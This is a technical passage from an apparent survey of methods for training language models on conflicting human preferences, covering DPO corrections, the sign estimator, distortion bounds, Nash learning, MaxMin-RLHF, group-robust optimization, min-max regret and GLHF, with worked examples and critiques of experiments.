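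The new term depends on how much people disagree. Standard methods can't estimate this from anonymous labels, but two labels from each person are enough. Developers train a second model to predict the probability that the same person chooses a given reply in one comparison and a given reply in another. They then apply the model to a single pair as if one person had judged it twice. Let *J*₁ be the predicted probability that the person picks the first reply both times, and *J*₂ the probability that they pick the first and then the second. Then *J*₁ + *J*₂ is the ordinary win rate, and *J*₁ − (*J*₁ + *J*₂)² is the variance of people's choice probabilities, which is zero if everyone is alike. Dividing this variance by σ′(Δ̄)² gives an estimate of the variance in reward.

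The correction works only for moderate disagreement, as the 70/30 example shows when we use the true averages and variances:

| | True win rate | DPO's approximation | With the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% value the reply at 3 less | 53% | 45% | 49% |
| 30% value the reply at 10 less | 51% | 9% | 95% |

In the first row, the correction closes about half of the gap. In the second, it overshoots so far that the result is useless.

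With more information, developers can find the average exactly. Suppose that the types are equally common, and that one person of each type labels every pair. Shirali and colleagues' method keeps only the pairs on which all the types agree. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the odds that a unanimous verdict favors the first reply are

$$\frac{\prod_u \sigma(\Delta_u)}{\prod_u \sigma(-\Delta_u)} \;=\; \exp\Big(\sum_u \Delta_u\Big) \;=\; \exp(n\bar\Delta),$$

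where *n* is the number of types. These odds depend only on the average difference. Developers can therefore run DPO on the unanimous pairs, with the policy's implied reward difference multiplied by *n*, and with enough data they will get the policy that maximizes average reward minus the KL penalty.

The method learns about a conflict from the cases in which the rankers agree. This works because people sometimes choose against their own preferences, and they do so less often when they feel strongly. In the three-answer case with equal shares and β = 1, the two rankers give the same verdict on A and C 47% of the time, and 55% of those verdicts favor C. With β = 10, they agree only 2% of the time. If they never chose against their preferences, they would never agree, and the method would have no data.

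When the types have unequal shares, far more labels go unused. The obvious way to represent a 55/45 split is to collect 11 labels from ranker 1's type and 9 from ranker 2's for every pair. Even with β = 1, all twenty labels would agree on A versus C about once in 860,000 attempts. A cleverer loss of the same kind wouldn't help, because Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, any loss that trains the policy directly and finds the right answer in the limit must ignore every pair on which the types disagree.

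As a practical alternative to direct training, they suggest that developers fit a separate reward model for each type of labeler, average the rewards, relabel the comparisons with the average and then run DPO. This uses all the data, but someone has to know or infer each labeler's type, and every additional type requires another reward model.

Shirali and colleagues tested the first two methods in a small artificial environment with 40 prompts, 40 possible responses and three types of user. DPO favored the middle, while the best policy favored two responses on either side of it. The Taylor correction moved the policy toward those two responses, and multiplying the correction by more than the theoretical factor of 1 moved it further. Training on unanimous pairs came close to the best policy.

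They then fine-tuned the language model Llama-3-8B on a public dataset of chatbot replies, with three simulated types of people who wanted long, short or medium-length text. A reward model trained on anonymous labels ordered 89.6% of test pairs according to the true average, and one trained on unanimous labels ordered 93.9% correctly. For DPO, the figures were 67.4% and 71.7%. These comparisons don't account for the data that requiring unanimity would discard, because the researchers redrew the simulated labels for each pair until all three types agreed. Real annotators would have left many pairs without a unanimous label. Preferences about length are also unusually easy for a model to learn.

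### The sign estimator

In October 2025, Aouad and colleagues proposed a method that needs only anonymous labels. They avoid the impossibility result by assuming that people's utilities are distributed symmetrically around the average, so someone who likes a reply more than average has a counterpart who likes it less by the same amount. The reply with the higher average utility then wins a majority of comparisons.

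To see why, let *t* be the average difference in utility between two replies and let δ be one person's deviation from it. The win rate is the average of σ(*t* + δ). When *t* = 0, positive and negative deviations cancel and the win rate is exactly one-half. Since the win rate rises with *t*, it exceeds one-half whenever *t* is positive. (Aouad and colleagues state the symmetry assumption for one reply at a time, but the proof needs it to hold for the difference between two replies.)

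Standard reward learning tries to match every win rate, while the *sign estimator* only tries to put the majority's choice first. It looks for the reward that minimizes

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\big[(2Y-1)\,\operatorname{sign}\!\big(r(y_1)-r(y_2)\big)\big],$$

where *Y* is 1 if the person chose *y*₁ and 0 otherwise. This amounts to minimizing the number of labels that the reward contradicts. The sign function is flat except for a jump at zero, so gradients give no guidance. Aouad and colleagues therefore train with a smooth curve and make it steeper as training proceeds.

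For linear rewards, the method recovers the direction of the average weights but not their length, so developers still have to decide how strong the reward should be relative to the KL penalty. The proven bound on the error in the direction falls with the cube root of the number of labels, so halving the bound takes about eight times as many labels.

The symmetry assumption holds for the normally distributed preferences that economists often use. It fails when a large group has a mild preference and a small group has a strong one. In the 70/30 example, the sign estimator would favor the reply that wins 51% of comparisons, just as standard reward learning does. In the 55/45 case with noise-free labels, it would put A first for the same reason. Taking the most common label for each pair before fitting a reward, which Halpern and colleagues identify with the Copeland rule, would also put A first.

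The sign estimator did better in simulation than these examples might suggest. Aouad and colleagues used 200 "digital twins", personas based on interviews with real people, and had GPT-4o-mini estimate each persona's preferences over 43,834 pairs of chatbot replies. They fitted a linear reward to each persona and treated the average of these rewards as the truth. Standard reward learning produced weights at an angle of 63° to the true average, compared with 41° for the sign estimator. The share of pairs on which the learned reward disagreed with the true average fell from 12% or 13% to about 8%. The personas' preferences didn't satisfy the symmetry assumption, so the method can help even when that assumption fails.

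The sign estimator also beat a method that sorts people into clusters and fits a reward to each. With two clusters, that method did better than standard reward learning, but its accuracy declined with three or five. It had only five comparisons from each simulated person, which is little evidence for assigning anyone to a cluster. The simulated people's choice probabilities also differed by only 10 percentage points on average. When the researchers exaggerated these differences, the sign estimator's advantage grew. The researchers didn't train a policy on the resulting reward.

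### Distortion

None of these experiments shows how bad a method can be when its assumptions fail. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, studied the worst case. They assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that each person follows the Bradley–Terry model with the same β. Let *W*(π) be the average utility of policy π. The *distortion* of a training method is

$$\sup_{\text{populations}}\; \frac{\max_{\pi} W(\pi)}{W(\pi_{\text{method}})},$$

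with unlimited data. A distortion of 2 means that the method always achieves at least half of the best possible average, and for some populations achieves no more than about half.

Every method has some distortion if each person supplies only one comparison. To prove this, Gölz and colleagues construct a population in which a small minority values one special answer at 1 and all others at 0. The majority values the special answer at 0 and every other answer at a small amount ε. The minority is just large enough that the special answer wins exactly half of its comparisons. All the other answers tie with each other, so every win rate is 50% and the labels don't show which answer is special. When there are many answers, a method is unlikely to pick it.

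With β = 5 and ε = 0.01, the minority has to be 2.5% of the population. The special answer then has an average utility of 0.0247, and each of the others has 0.0098, which is 2.5 times lower. To get the general formula, let *m* be the minority's share. A win rate of one-half requires

$$m\big(\sigma(\beta)-\tfrac12\big) = (1-m)\big(\tfrac12-\sigma(-\beta\varepsilon)\big) \approx (1-m)\,\frac{\beta\varepsilon}{4}.$$

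The ratio of average utilities is *m*/((1 − *m*)ε), which as ε goes to zero becomes

$$\frac{\beta/4}{\sigma(\beta)-\frac12} \;=\; \frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}.$$

No method can guarantee a lower distortion than this. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) shows that the limit applies at every sample size, even if the method chooses each pair based on earlier comparisons. Asking each person two or more linked questions could in principle help, because it might show that the special answer's supporters are indifferent among the others. But Gölz and colleagues prove that these questions don't help any method that gives little probability to an answer that loses to every other answer by majority vote. RLHF without a KL constraint is one such method.

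For RLHF without a KL constraint, Gölz and colleagues prove that the distortion is at most the square of the same formula:

| β | Chance of picking an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Upper bound for RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.0 | 25 |

For large β, RLHF's distortion is provably at least about β, or twice the lowest possible. The same bounds apply to leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena, which rank language models by fitting one Bradley–Terry score per model to users' votes. The top-ranked model may therefore be much less useful to the average user than a lower-ranked one.

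The guarantees get worse as people choose more consistently, but a large ratio can correspond to a small loss. In the 2.5% example, choosing the wrong answer lowers utility by 0.015 on a scale from 0 to 1. The ratio also depends on where the scale's zero is set. If every utility in that example were 0.5 higher, the ratio would fall to 1.03.

### When the policy must stay near the reference

RLHF can do far worse when the policy has to stay within a fixed KL divergence of the reference policy. Gölz and colleagues prove that the distortion can then grow exponentially with β. Their proof uses three answers, which we'll call popular, mild and niche. The numbers below are for β = 5.

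| | Majority's utility (97% of people) | Minority's utility (3%) | Average utility | Win rate against the popular answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular | 1 | 0 | 0.97 | n/a |
| Mild | 0.2 | 0 | 0.194 | 3.2% |
| Niche | 0 | 1 | 0.03 | 3.6% |

The mild and niche answers both usually lose to the popular one, but the niche answer beats it slightly more often because a devoted minority prefers it. If the popular answer appears in comparisons about 150 times as often as either of the others, nearly all the evidence about the mild and niche answers comes from comparisons with the popular one. The niche answer therefore gets a higher reward than the mild one, even though the mild answer wins 71% of direct comparisons between the two.

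This mistake wouldn't matter if the policy could give the popular answer. But suppose the reference policy almost never gives it, and splits its replies evenly between the mild and niche answers. Suppose also that the KL limit is log 2, just enough to move all the probability from an even split to a single answer. As the popular answer's reference probability goes to zero, the policy trained with RLHF almost always gives the niche answer, for an average utility of 0.03. Always giving the mild answer would yield 0.194, about 6.5 times as much. With β = 10, a minority of 0.02% and a suitably lopsided mix of comparisons, the ratio is about 500.

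The example depends on an extreme mismatch between the answers people compare and the answers the reference policy gives. If the reference policy gave the popular answer just once in a million replies, the ratio at β = 5 would drop from 6.5 to about 1.2. Training would then use much of the KL allowance to make the popular answer more likely, which would raise average satisfaction.

*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, a 2026 follow-up by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, confirms that the mismatch is responsible. They analyzed RLHF with reward clipping, which limits how extreme the learned rewards can be. Let *B* be an upper bound on the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's probability in the comparison data and its probability under the reference policy. In a regime they describe as representative, the distortion grows in proportion to β*B*, apart from logarithmic factors. If the comparisons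 come from the reference policy itself, the distortion grows only in proportion to β, which is the best possible up to a constant factor. Because *B* is a logarithm, the loss can be very large only if the ratio is extremely large.

This result makes the exponential bound a much weaker criticism of ordinary RLHF. It also gives developers a reason to collect comparisons of replies from the model they are about to train. Doing so conflicts with the earlier suggestion to show people deliberately diverse replies, which reveals more disagreement but increases the mismatch. Gölz and colleagues also prove that RLHF's distortion has no upper limit if the two replies in a comparison may depend on each other arbitrarily, as when a leaderboard matches models with similar rankings.

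### Nash learning

Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues introduced, never assigns rewards to individual replies. It treats training as a game between two policies. Each policy produces a reply, a randomly chosen person picks one, and the policy that produced it scores a point from the other. The method looks for

$$\max_{\pi_1}\min_{\pi_2}\; \mathbb{E}_{y_1\sim\pi_1,\,y_2\sim\pi_2}\big[\,p(y_1\succ y_2)-p(y_2\succ y_1)\,\big],$$

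where both policies must stay within the same KL divergence of the reference policy. The solution is a *Nash equilibrium* strategy. Since the game is symmetric, neither side can have an advantage when both play well, so this policy wins at least half the time on average against any other permitted policy. In practice, developers approximate it by training a policy against copies of itself.

Without the KL limit, this is a voting rule called *maximal lotteries*, which Peter Fishburn studied in 1984. Hollender and Kraiczy note that the payoff can be either the win rate or the margin of victory, because each is a simple rescaling of the other. If one answer beats every other by majority vote, the rule always chooses it. Otherwise it may randomize. Suppose 40% of people order the answers A, C, B, another 35% order them C, B, A, and 25% order them B, A, C. Then A beats C with 65% of the votes,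 C beats B with 75%, and B beats A with 60%. The maximal lottery gives A half the time, B 30% and C 20%, and on average it gets half the votes against each of the three answers. No single reward can represent a cycle like this, which *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) calls a critical limitation of RLHF.

Gölz and colleagues prove that Nash learning has the lowest distortion any method can guarantee, with or without a KL limit. Their proof starts with an inequality about one person's choice between replies worth *u* and *v* to her:

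$$\sigma\big(\beta(u-v)\big)-\tfrac12 \;\le\; \beta\,(L\,u-\ell\,v), \qquad L=\tfrac14,\quad \ell=\frac{\sigma(\beta)-\frac12}{\beta}.$$

*L* is the slope of the sigmoid at zero, where it is steepest, and ℓ is its average slope between 0 and β. If *u* is at least *v*, the sigmoid lies below its tangent at zero, so the left-hand side is at most β*L*(*u* − *v*). If *u* is less than *v*, the sigmoid lies below the straight line joining its values at −β and 0, so the left-hand side is at most βℓ(*u* − *v*). Because ℓ is no larger than *L*, both bounds are at most β(*Lu* − ℓ*v*).

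The right-hand side is linear in *u* and *v*, so averaging over people turns it into a statement about average utilities, however much those people disagree. Now let Nash learning's policy π<sub>N</sub> play against π\*, the permitted policy with the highest average utility. Since π<sub>N</sub> wins at least half the time,

$$0 \;\le\; \beta\,\big(L\,W(\pi_N)-\ell\,W(\pi^*)\big), \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{W(\pi^*)}{W(\pi_N)} \;\le\; \frac{L}{\ell} \;=\; \frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}.$$

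This matches the lower bound exactly. The proof compares π<sub>N</sub> with π\* directly. A Borda winner only has to do well against the answers people happened to compare, so the proof for RLHF has to use the inequality twice, which squares its bound. Gölz and colleagues suggest that β may be about 4.6, the value at which someone picks her least favorite answer over her favorite 1% of the time. Nash learning would then achieve at least 43% of the best possible average satisfaction.

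Nash learning has the better worst-case guarantee, but RLHF can still do better in some cases. In the 55/45 version of the three-answer case, A beats both other answers by majority vote once β exceeds about 4.5, so Nash learning without a KL limit always gives A. RLHF still favors C until β reaches about 5.6. Between those values, average satisfaction is 0.55 under Nash learning and can be nearly 0.60 under RLHF. With noise-free labels, both methods choose A.

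### A high average with nothing for ranker 2

At the original shares of 80% and 20%, these methods have no mistake to correct, because A has the highest average utility and also beats both other answers with 80% of the vote. Nash learning without a KL constraint always gives A and leaves ranker 2 with a utility of 0. The ratio that defines distortion is exactly 1, the lowest it can be. Combining separate reward models for each type in proportion to the types' shares would lead to the same policy, with more certainty that it was the utilitarian one.

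A KL penalty softens this slightly. With λ = 0.25 and a reference policy that gives each answer one-third of the time, Nash learning gives A 85% of the time, C 9% and B 6%. Ranker 2's expected utility is 0.12, still far below the 0.533 she had before training.

Learning the true average instead of counting wins raises ranker 2's utility from 0 to 0.6 when her group is 45% of the population. Below the 40% threshold, she gets nothing however accurately the developers measure everyone's utility. Gölz and colleagues acknowledge that a high average is necessary but not sufficient, and leave open how to extend distortion to fairness. Shirali and colleagues accept that a policymaker might give disadvantaged people more weight. If ranker 2's group were 20% of the customers, the policymaker would have to more than double her weight to change the policy at all.

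## Training for the worst-off ranker

Under the maximin rule, the policy would answer C even when ranker 2's group is only 20% of the customers. To train a language model by this rule, developers have to repeatedly estimate which ranker is worst off and update the policy in that ranker's favor.

### The MaxMin-RLHF loop

Chakraborty and colleagues followed their proof about the harm of pooling with a method for avoiding it, MaxMin-RLHF. It looks for the policy that solves

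$$\max_\pi\;\Big[\min_u\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\,[\,r_u(x,y)\,]\;-\;\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\Big],$$

where *r*<sub>u</sub> is the reward of cluster *u*. The training goes as follows:

1. Sort the labelers into clusters by their choices, using a version of expectation–maximization that puts each person wholly in one cluster, and fit one reward model per cluster.
2. Estimate the average reward that each cluster gets from the current policy.
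3. Pick the cluster with the lowest average.
4. Update the policy with PPO on that cluster's reward alone, minus the KL penalty.
5. Go back to step 2.

The policy can swing back and forth because step 3 picks a single cluster. This happens in the three-answer case with λ = 0.1 if each round trains the policy fully on the chosen reward. If the first round uses ranker 1's reward, the policy answers A 98% of the time, which leaves ranker 2 with a utility of 0.01. The next round trains on ranker 2's reward, and the policy then answers B 98% of the time. Ranker 1 is now worst off, so the cycle repeats. Each ranker's utility averages 0.50 over the two policies, less than the 0.533 they had before training. No round trains the policy toward C, because neither ranker likes it best.

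A single PPO update changes the policy much less than this. When the steps are small, alternating between the two rewards is almost the same as training on their average, which favors C. The policy then oscillates around the right answer, by an amount that depends on the step size. Errors in the estimates from step 2 add to the oscillation, since two clusters with nearly equal averages can switch order by chance.

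*Soft weights* reduce the problem. Each cluster keeps a weight α<sub>u</sub>, and the policy trains on the weighted sum of all the rewards. After each round, developers multiply α<sub>u</sub> by exp(−η*V*<sub>u</sub>), where *V*<sub>u</sub> is the cluster's current average reward and η is a step size, and then rescale the weights to sum to one. If the weights start equal, η = 1 and the rankers' average rewards are 0.7 and 0.4, the new weights are 43% and 57%. The hard rule would have used 0% and 100%. Soft weights can still overshoot if η is large. With equal weights and λ = 0.1, the best policy answers C 58% of the time and A and B 21% each, which gives each ranker a utility of 0.56. This policy is also the exact solution of the maximin problem above.

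Steps 2 and 3 also assume that the reward models share a scale, which the Bradley–Terry loss does not ensure. If ranker 2's model scored everything 1 point higher, it would fit her choices just as well, but ranker 1 would always look worse off, and the loop would train the policy to answer A. Developers can remove this offset by subtracting each model's average score for replies from the reference policy. "Worst off" then means "has gained least from training", and that person may not have the lowest utility. The subtraction also doesn't put the rewards in the same units, so a cluster that chooses more consistently will still have larger rewards.

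### Win rates with simulated users

In their larger experiment, Chakraborty and colleagues used Tulu2-7B, an open language model with 7 billion parameters, and three pairs of opposed user groups simulated by GPT-4. One pair was the elementary-school and PhD-level users from the earlier reward-model test. Each trained model and the original Tulu2-7B answered the same 50 prompts, and GPT-4 judged which reply each group would prefer. The table gives each trained model's win rate, with the 10:1 majority group listed first.

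| | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.5% / 60.0% | 54.5% / 56.0% | 57.8% / 55.6% |
| Pooled training, 1:1 | 56.0% / 52.0% | 53.7% / 54.0% | 55.9% / 52.6% |
| Pooled training, 10:1 | 55.1% / 45.1% | 54.0% / 46.0% | 56.0% / 45.0% |

Pooled training at 10:1 made the model worse than the original for every minority, and MaxMin-RLHF made it better for every group. But the paper describes fitting the cluster rewards to 60 users split evenly between the two groups, so the 1:1 row seems the fairer comparison. Compared with that row, MaxMin-RLHF's gain for the second group is 8 points in the first pair and 2 to 3 points in the others. With 50 prompts, each win rate has a margin of error of about 14 points, so differences of this size could easily be chance, although the second group gains in all three pairs.

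GPT-4 both simulated the users and judged the replies, so the results show how well the method satisfies users as GPT-4 simulates them. The clustering was also unusually easy. It sorted everyone correctly after four iterations, which would be unlikely with real labelers whose preferences are mixed or mild.

The smaller GPT-2 test on movie reviews is evidence of neglect of the minority more than of conflict between the groups. In the comparison data, the majority was nearly indifferent to length and the minority to sentiment, so the policy could have served the minority with almost no loss to the majority. The test therefore can't show how much a majority loses under maximin when the two groups want opposite things.

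### Group Robust Preference Optimization

Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, apply the worst-case idea to DPO, without separate reward models. (They abbreviate the method to GRPO, as others do the unrelated "group relative policy optimization".) The method needs to know each labeler's group. If *L*<sub>g</sub>(π) is the average DPO loss on the comparisons from group *g*, the objective is

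$$\min_\pi\,\max_g\, L_g(\pi)\;=\;\min_\pi\,\max_{\alpha}\,\sum_g \alpha_g L_g(\pi),$$

where the weights α<sub>g</sub> are nonnegative and sum to one. The two sides are equal because the highest weighted average of the losses puts all the weight on the largest.

Training gives each group *g* a soft weight α<sub>g</sub>. At each step, the algorithm draws one comparison at random from the whole dataset. If the comparison has loss ℓ and comes from group *g*, which supplied *N*<sub>g</sub> of the *N* comparisons, the algorithm multiplies α<sub>g</sub> by exp(ηℓ*N*/*N*<sub>g</sub>), rescales the weights, and takes a gradient step on the comparison, scaled by α<sub>g</sub>*N*/*N*<sub>g</sub>. A group with a tenth of the data is drawn a tenth of the time, but the factor *N*/*N*<sub>g</sub> makes each of its comparisons count ten times as much, so its size alone doesn't put it at a disadvantage.

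When developers train only the last layer of the network, the loss is convex and the method provably converges. After *T* steps, the worst group's loss exceeds the lowest achievable value by at most an amount proportional to 1/√*T*. The proof applies to the average of the parameters over all the steps, but the published algorithm returns the final parameters. The proof also doesn't cover training the whole network.

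The method also adds the group's name to the prompt. A flexible enough policy can then answer A to ranker 1 and B to ranker 2, which removes the conflict. Ramesh and colleagues prove that, for given rewards, the worst-case objective then has the same best policy as the ordinary one. Weighting the groups matters only because real models have limited capacity and data, so training that helps one group can hurt another.

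If the prompt doesn't name the group, a low worst-case loss does not guarantee a high worst-case utility. If both rankers always pick the answer they prefer, the worst-case loss is lowest when they have equal weight, and every pair of answers then splits 50–50. The best fit gives all three answers the same reward, which leaves the reference policy unchanged and gives each ranker a utility of 0.533. Always answering C would be better for both rankers, but the labels don't show this because the two rankers' choices cancel out.

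Ramesh and colleagues tested the method with Gemma-2B, a small language model, on survey questions from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. They replaced the DPO loss with a squared loss that is less likely to push probabilities to extremes. Compared with ordinary training on the same loss, the method improved loss and accuracy for the worst-predicted country. It put more weight on two countries, apparently Egypt and Japan, that the model had predicted poorly before preference training. Japan had supplied the most questions, so a shortage of data doesn't explain why the model predicted it poorly. In synthetic tests where groups were equally large but unequally hard to learn, the adaptive weights helped when weighting by inverse group size could not.

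The survey test provides little evidence about minorities within countries. For each question, the researchers treated the country's most popular option as the winner and a random other option as the loser, so each country counted as one person with the majority's opinion.

### High loss or noisy labels

A group can have a high loss because the policy serves it badly or because its labels are noisy. For example, if group 1 picks one reply over another 95% of the time and group 2 picks its favorite 60% of the time, group 2's labels are noisier.

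| | Policy's predicted rate | True rate | Current loss | Lowest possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 55% | 95% | 0.61 | 0.20 |
| Group 2 | 60% | 60% | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The policy already predicts group 2 perfectly, so further training can't lower that group's loss. But group 2's loss is the larger of the two, so the algorithm keeps shifting weight to it and away from group 1, the only group that could gain. Brodkey and colleagues point out that, in general, the method limits the largest loss, not how far each group's loss is above the lowest it could be. Developers could estimate this gap by training a separate policy for each group and subtracting that policy's loss, as a baseline, from the group's loss under the shared policy. This requires an extra training run per group, and a group with few labels will have a poorly estimated baseline.

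### Min-max regret

Chidambaram and colleagues make a similar correction with rewards in place of losses. Let π<sub>k</sub> be the best policy for cluster *k* alone. The cluster's *regret* is the reward it loses by getting π instead:

$$R_k(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_k}[r_k]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r_k]=\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_k}\!\left[\log\frac{\pi_k}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\right]-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\log\frac{\pi_k}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\right].$$

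The second form uses the DPO identity between rewards and policies, so developers can calculate regret from the cluster policies without a reward model. The method then minimizes the policy's maximum regret, with a KL penalty.

In the three-answer case, each ranker's favorite answer is worth 1, so regret is just 1 minus utility and the rule chooses C, as maximin does. The two rules differ when one ranker can't get much from any answer:

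| | Ranker 1's utility | Ranker 2's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Answer E | 1 | 0.2 |
| Answer F | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Maximin always gives F, because ranker 2 gets 0.3 from it and only 0.2 from E. Ranker 1 loses 0.7 so that ranker 2 can gain 0.1. Always giving E would cause a regret of 0.1 for ranker 2 and none for ranker 1, while always giving F would cause a regret of 0.7 for ranker 1 and none for ranker 2. Giving E seven-eighths of the time minimizes the maximum regret, and each ranker's regret is then 0.0875 on average.

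Which choice is fairer depends on why ranker 2's utilities are low. If she cares less about this prompt, there is little reason to make ranker 1 give up so much. If they are low because she is badly off, Sen's argument about the disabled person applies, and a rule that doesn't account for her level of utility leaves out the reason for helping her.

A practical advantage of regret is that adding a constant to a ranker's rewards doesn't change it, but different rankers' rewards must still be measured in a common unit. Tripling ranker 2's utilities in the three-answer case, for example, moves the min-max regret policy from C to a mixture of 44% B and 56% C. A ranker would therefore gain by exaggerating the strength of her preferences, unlike under maximin.

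Minimizing the maximum regret directly takes a lot of computation because developers have to keep sampling from the policy and scoring the samples with every cluster's policy. Chidambaram and colleagues use an approximation that takes less computation. They weight each person's comparisons by averaging the cluster weights according to how likely that person is to belong to each cluster. They train the policy with weighted DPO for a few hundred batches, then measure each cluster's regret and give more weight to clusters with higher regret.

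They also describe a version that needs no further training, because it only picks the best random mixture of the existing cluster policies. The calculation provably converges, but this version can miss a compromise. If one cluster policy always answers A and the other always answers B, the best mixture leaves each ranker with a regret of 0.5, whereas answering C would leave each with 0.4.

The table gives the largest regret of any cluster in the opinion-poll and personality simulations described earlier.

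| | Opinion polls | Personality types |
|---|---|---|
| Min-max regret (cheaper version) | 1.73 | 3.44 |
| Ordinary DPO | 3.18 | 4.14 |
| Cluster policy picked at random | 3.54 | 6.26 |

The reduction relative to DPO is 46% on the polls and 17% on the personality data, where one cluster's regret rose from 1.46 to 1.74. The poll result probably involves little real conflict, because the shared policy had no regret for three of the four clusters, meaning it did at least as well for them as their own policies did. Ordinary DPO had already achieved this for two clusters.

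It's also unclear how much the regret weighting contributed. In the printed update rule, each weight depends only on the latest regret. With the paper's step size of 0.01, a cluster with a regret of 3.5 would get only about 4% more weight than a cluster with none. If the code accumulates regret over its 20 rounds, as such methods usually do, the difference could reach a factor of two. If it doesn't, most of the improvement must have come from giving the clusters roughly equal weight, which a developer could do without measuring regret.

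### Tiny groups and extreme groups

Min-max regret ignores a group's size, as maximin does, so a few mislabeled or malicious accounts could determine the policy for everyone if the clustering made them a group. Ramesh and colleagues provide a parameter χ between 0 and 1 that mixes the average loss with the worst-case loss:

$$(1-\chi)\sum_g w_g L_g(\pi)\;+\;\chi\,\max_g L_g(\pi).$$

*w*<sub>g</sub> is a fixed weight, such as the group's share of the population. The objective is the weighted average loss at χ = 0 and the worst-case loss at χ = 1. In between, no group's total weight can exceed (1 − χ)*w*<sub>g</sub> + χ.

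We can apply the same mixture to utilities in the three-answer case. If ranker 2 makes up 20% of the population, the policy switches from always A to always C when χ passes 0.25. If ranker 2 makes up 0.1%, it switches only when χ passes about 0.40. Setting χ to 0.3 would therefore protect ranker 2's group if it were a fifth of the customers, but not if it were one in a thousand. Ramesh and colleagues leave open how to choose χ, and that choice is as much a value judgment as the choice of weights.

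An extreme group is harder to accommodate. Suppose a few customers form a third ranker, who values answer D at 1 and A, B and C at 0, while D is worth 0 to rankers 1 and 2. Maximin now gives C 62.5% of the time and D 37.5%, which leaves all three rankers with a utility of 0.375 and reduces the utility of rankers 1 and 2 by more than a third.

Setting χ to 0.3 removes D from the policy, but it also removes Ranker 2's protection without helping Ranker 3. Ranker 3 is still the worst off and gets 0 from every mixture of A, B and C, so the worst-case term is the same for all of them. Only the average differs between these mixtures, so the policy goes back to always answering A.

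Developers could instead rule out D for everyone, as Gârbacea's shared safety limits would, and measure regret against the remaining answers. Ranker 3's best remaining answer is worth 0 to her, so she has no regret under any policy, and the regret rule again selects C. Maximin still couldn't distinguish between policies, because her utility would be 0 under all of them.

This only works if someone has decided that D is unacceptable. D's scores look just like those of the Pell Grant answer, which is worth 1 to ranker 2 and 0 to ranker 1, so a developer has to read the answers to know which one to rule out.

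### Guarantees for overlapping groups

All of these methods protect groups, so the result depends on how developers define the groups. Suppose the company divides its customers by region, and every region has the same 80/20 mix of rankers 1 and 2. The average utility of A is then 0.8 in every region, higher than that of B or C. Maximin over regions therefore always chooses A, and ranker 2 gets zero utility even though the worst-off region has the highest average it can get. Dividing customers by income would have separated the two rankers. Clustering people by their choices avoids guessing the right division, but it requires several answers known to come from the same person.

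In October 2026, Brodkey and colleagues proposed Groupwise Learning from Human Feedback (GLHF), which lets developers name many groups at once, including overlapping ones, and needs only one comparison per person. It extends Nash learning, a method for finding a policy that no other permitted policy beats on average. As with Ramesh and colleagues' method, the policy may answer people differently depending on their groups, so developers must know each user's groups both in training and after release.

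The benchmark for each group is the best fixed *lottery* for that group alone, with the same answer probabilities for every member. Both the benchmark and the lotteries that GLHF serves must stay within the same KL divergence of the reference policy. The theory covers one prompt with a fixed list of *m* answers. The utility guarantee also assumes that utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that everyone follows the Bradley–Terry model with the same β.

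If groups didn't overlap, developers could run Nash learning on each one. But a person in two groups can get only one lottery, and treating every combination of *K* groups separately could mean up to 2<sup>K</sup> small learning problems. GLHF keeps one lottery and one weight per group. A student in both the low-income and over-25 groups gets a weighted average of those two groups' lotteries. After she compares two answers, both lotteries shift toward the winner. A group's weight rises if its lottery did better in that comparison than the mixture she was served, and falls if it did worse. The final policy averages the policies from all training rounds.

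Brodkey and colleagues prove a bound that holds for all the groups at once, with a probability that the developer chooses. If *W*<sub>k</sub> is group *k*'s average utility and *W*<sub>k</sub>\* is its benchmark, then

$$W_k \;\ge\; \frac{\ell}{L}\,W_k^{*}-\frac{\varepsilon_k}{2\beta L},\qquad \varepsilon_k = 8\sqrt{\frac{RH}{T p_k}}+\frac{8RH}{T p_k}.$$

*L* and ℓ are the two slopes from the Nash learning proof, *T* is the number of comparisons and *p*<sub>k</sub> is group *k*'s share of the population. *R* is *m* − 1 if the algorithm chooses pairs using its current policy, and *m*(*m* − 1)/2 if it chooses them at random. *H* depends on the KL limit, the confidence level and the logarithm of the number of groups. As the data grows, ε<sub>k</sub> shrinks to zero and each group's distortion is at most *L*/ℓ, the same optimal factor that Nash learning achieves for the whole population.

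The error term depends heavily on group size. With three answers, two groups, no effective KL limit and 95% confidence, a million comparisons give an ε<sub>k</sub> of 0.07 for a group that makes up a fifth of the population and 0.34 for one that makes up a hundredth. A tiny group therefore gets a weak guarantee, but it can't impose its favorite answer on people outside it. The number of groups matters much less. Going from 2 groups to 1,000 requires only about 2.5 times as many comparisons for the same error, as long as the smallest group is no smaller than before. Being able to include so many groups is a good answer to the problem of choosing them, though a developer still has to think of income before the method can protect low-income students.

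The guarantee is much better when the members of a group want the same thing. If β = 5 and ranker 2's type is one of the named groups, her guaranteed minimum after a million comparisons is 0.37 out of a possible 1 under the general bound. A sharper theorem raises this to 0.93 because everyone in her group has the same favorite answer. If group membership is unrelated to what people want, as with the regions, no method can guarantee a better worst-case factor than *L*/ℓ.

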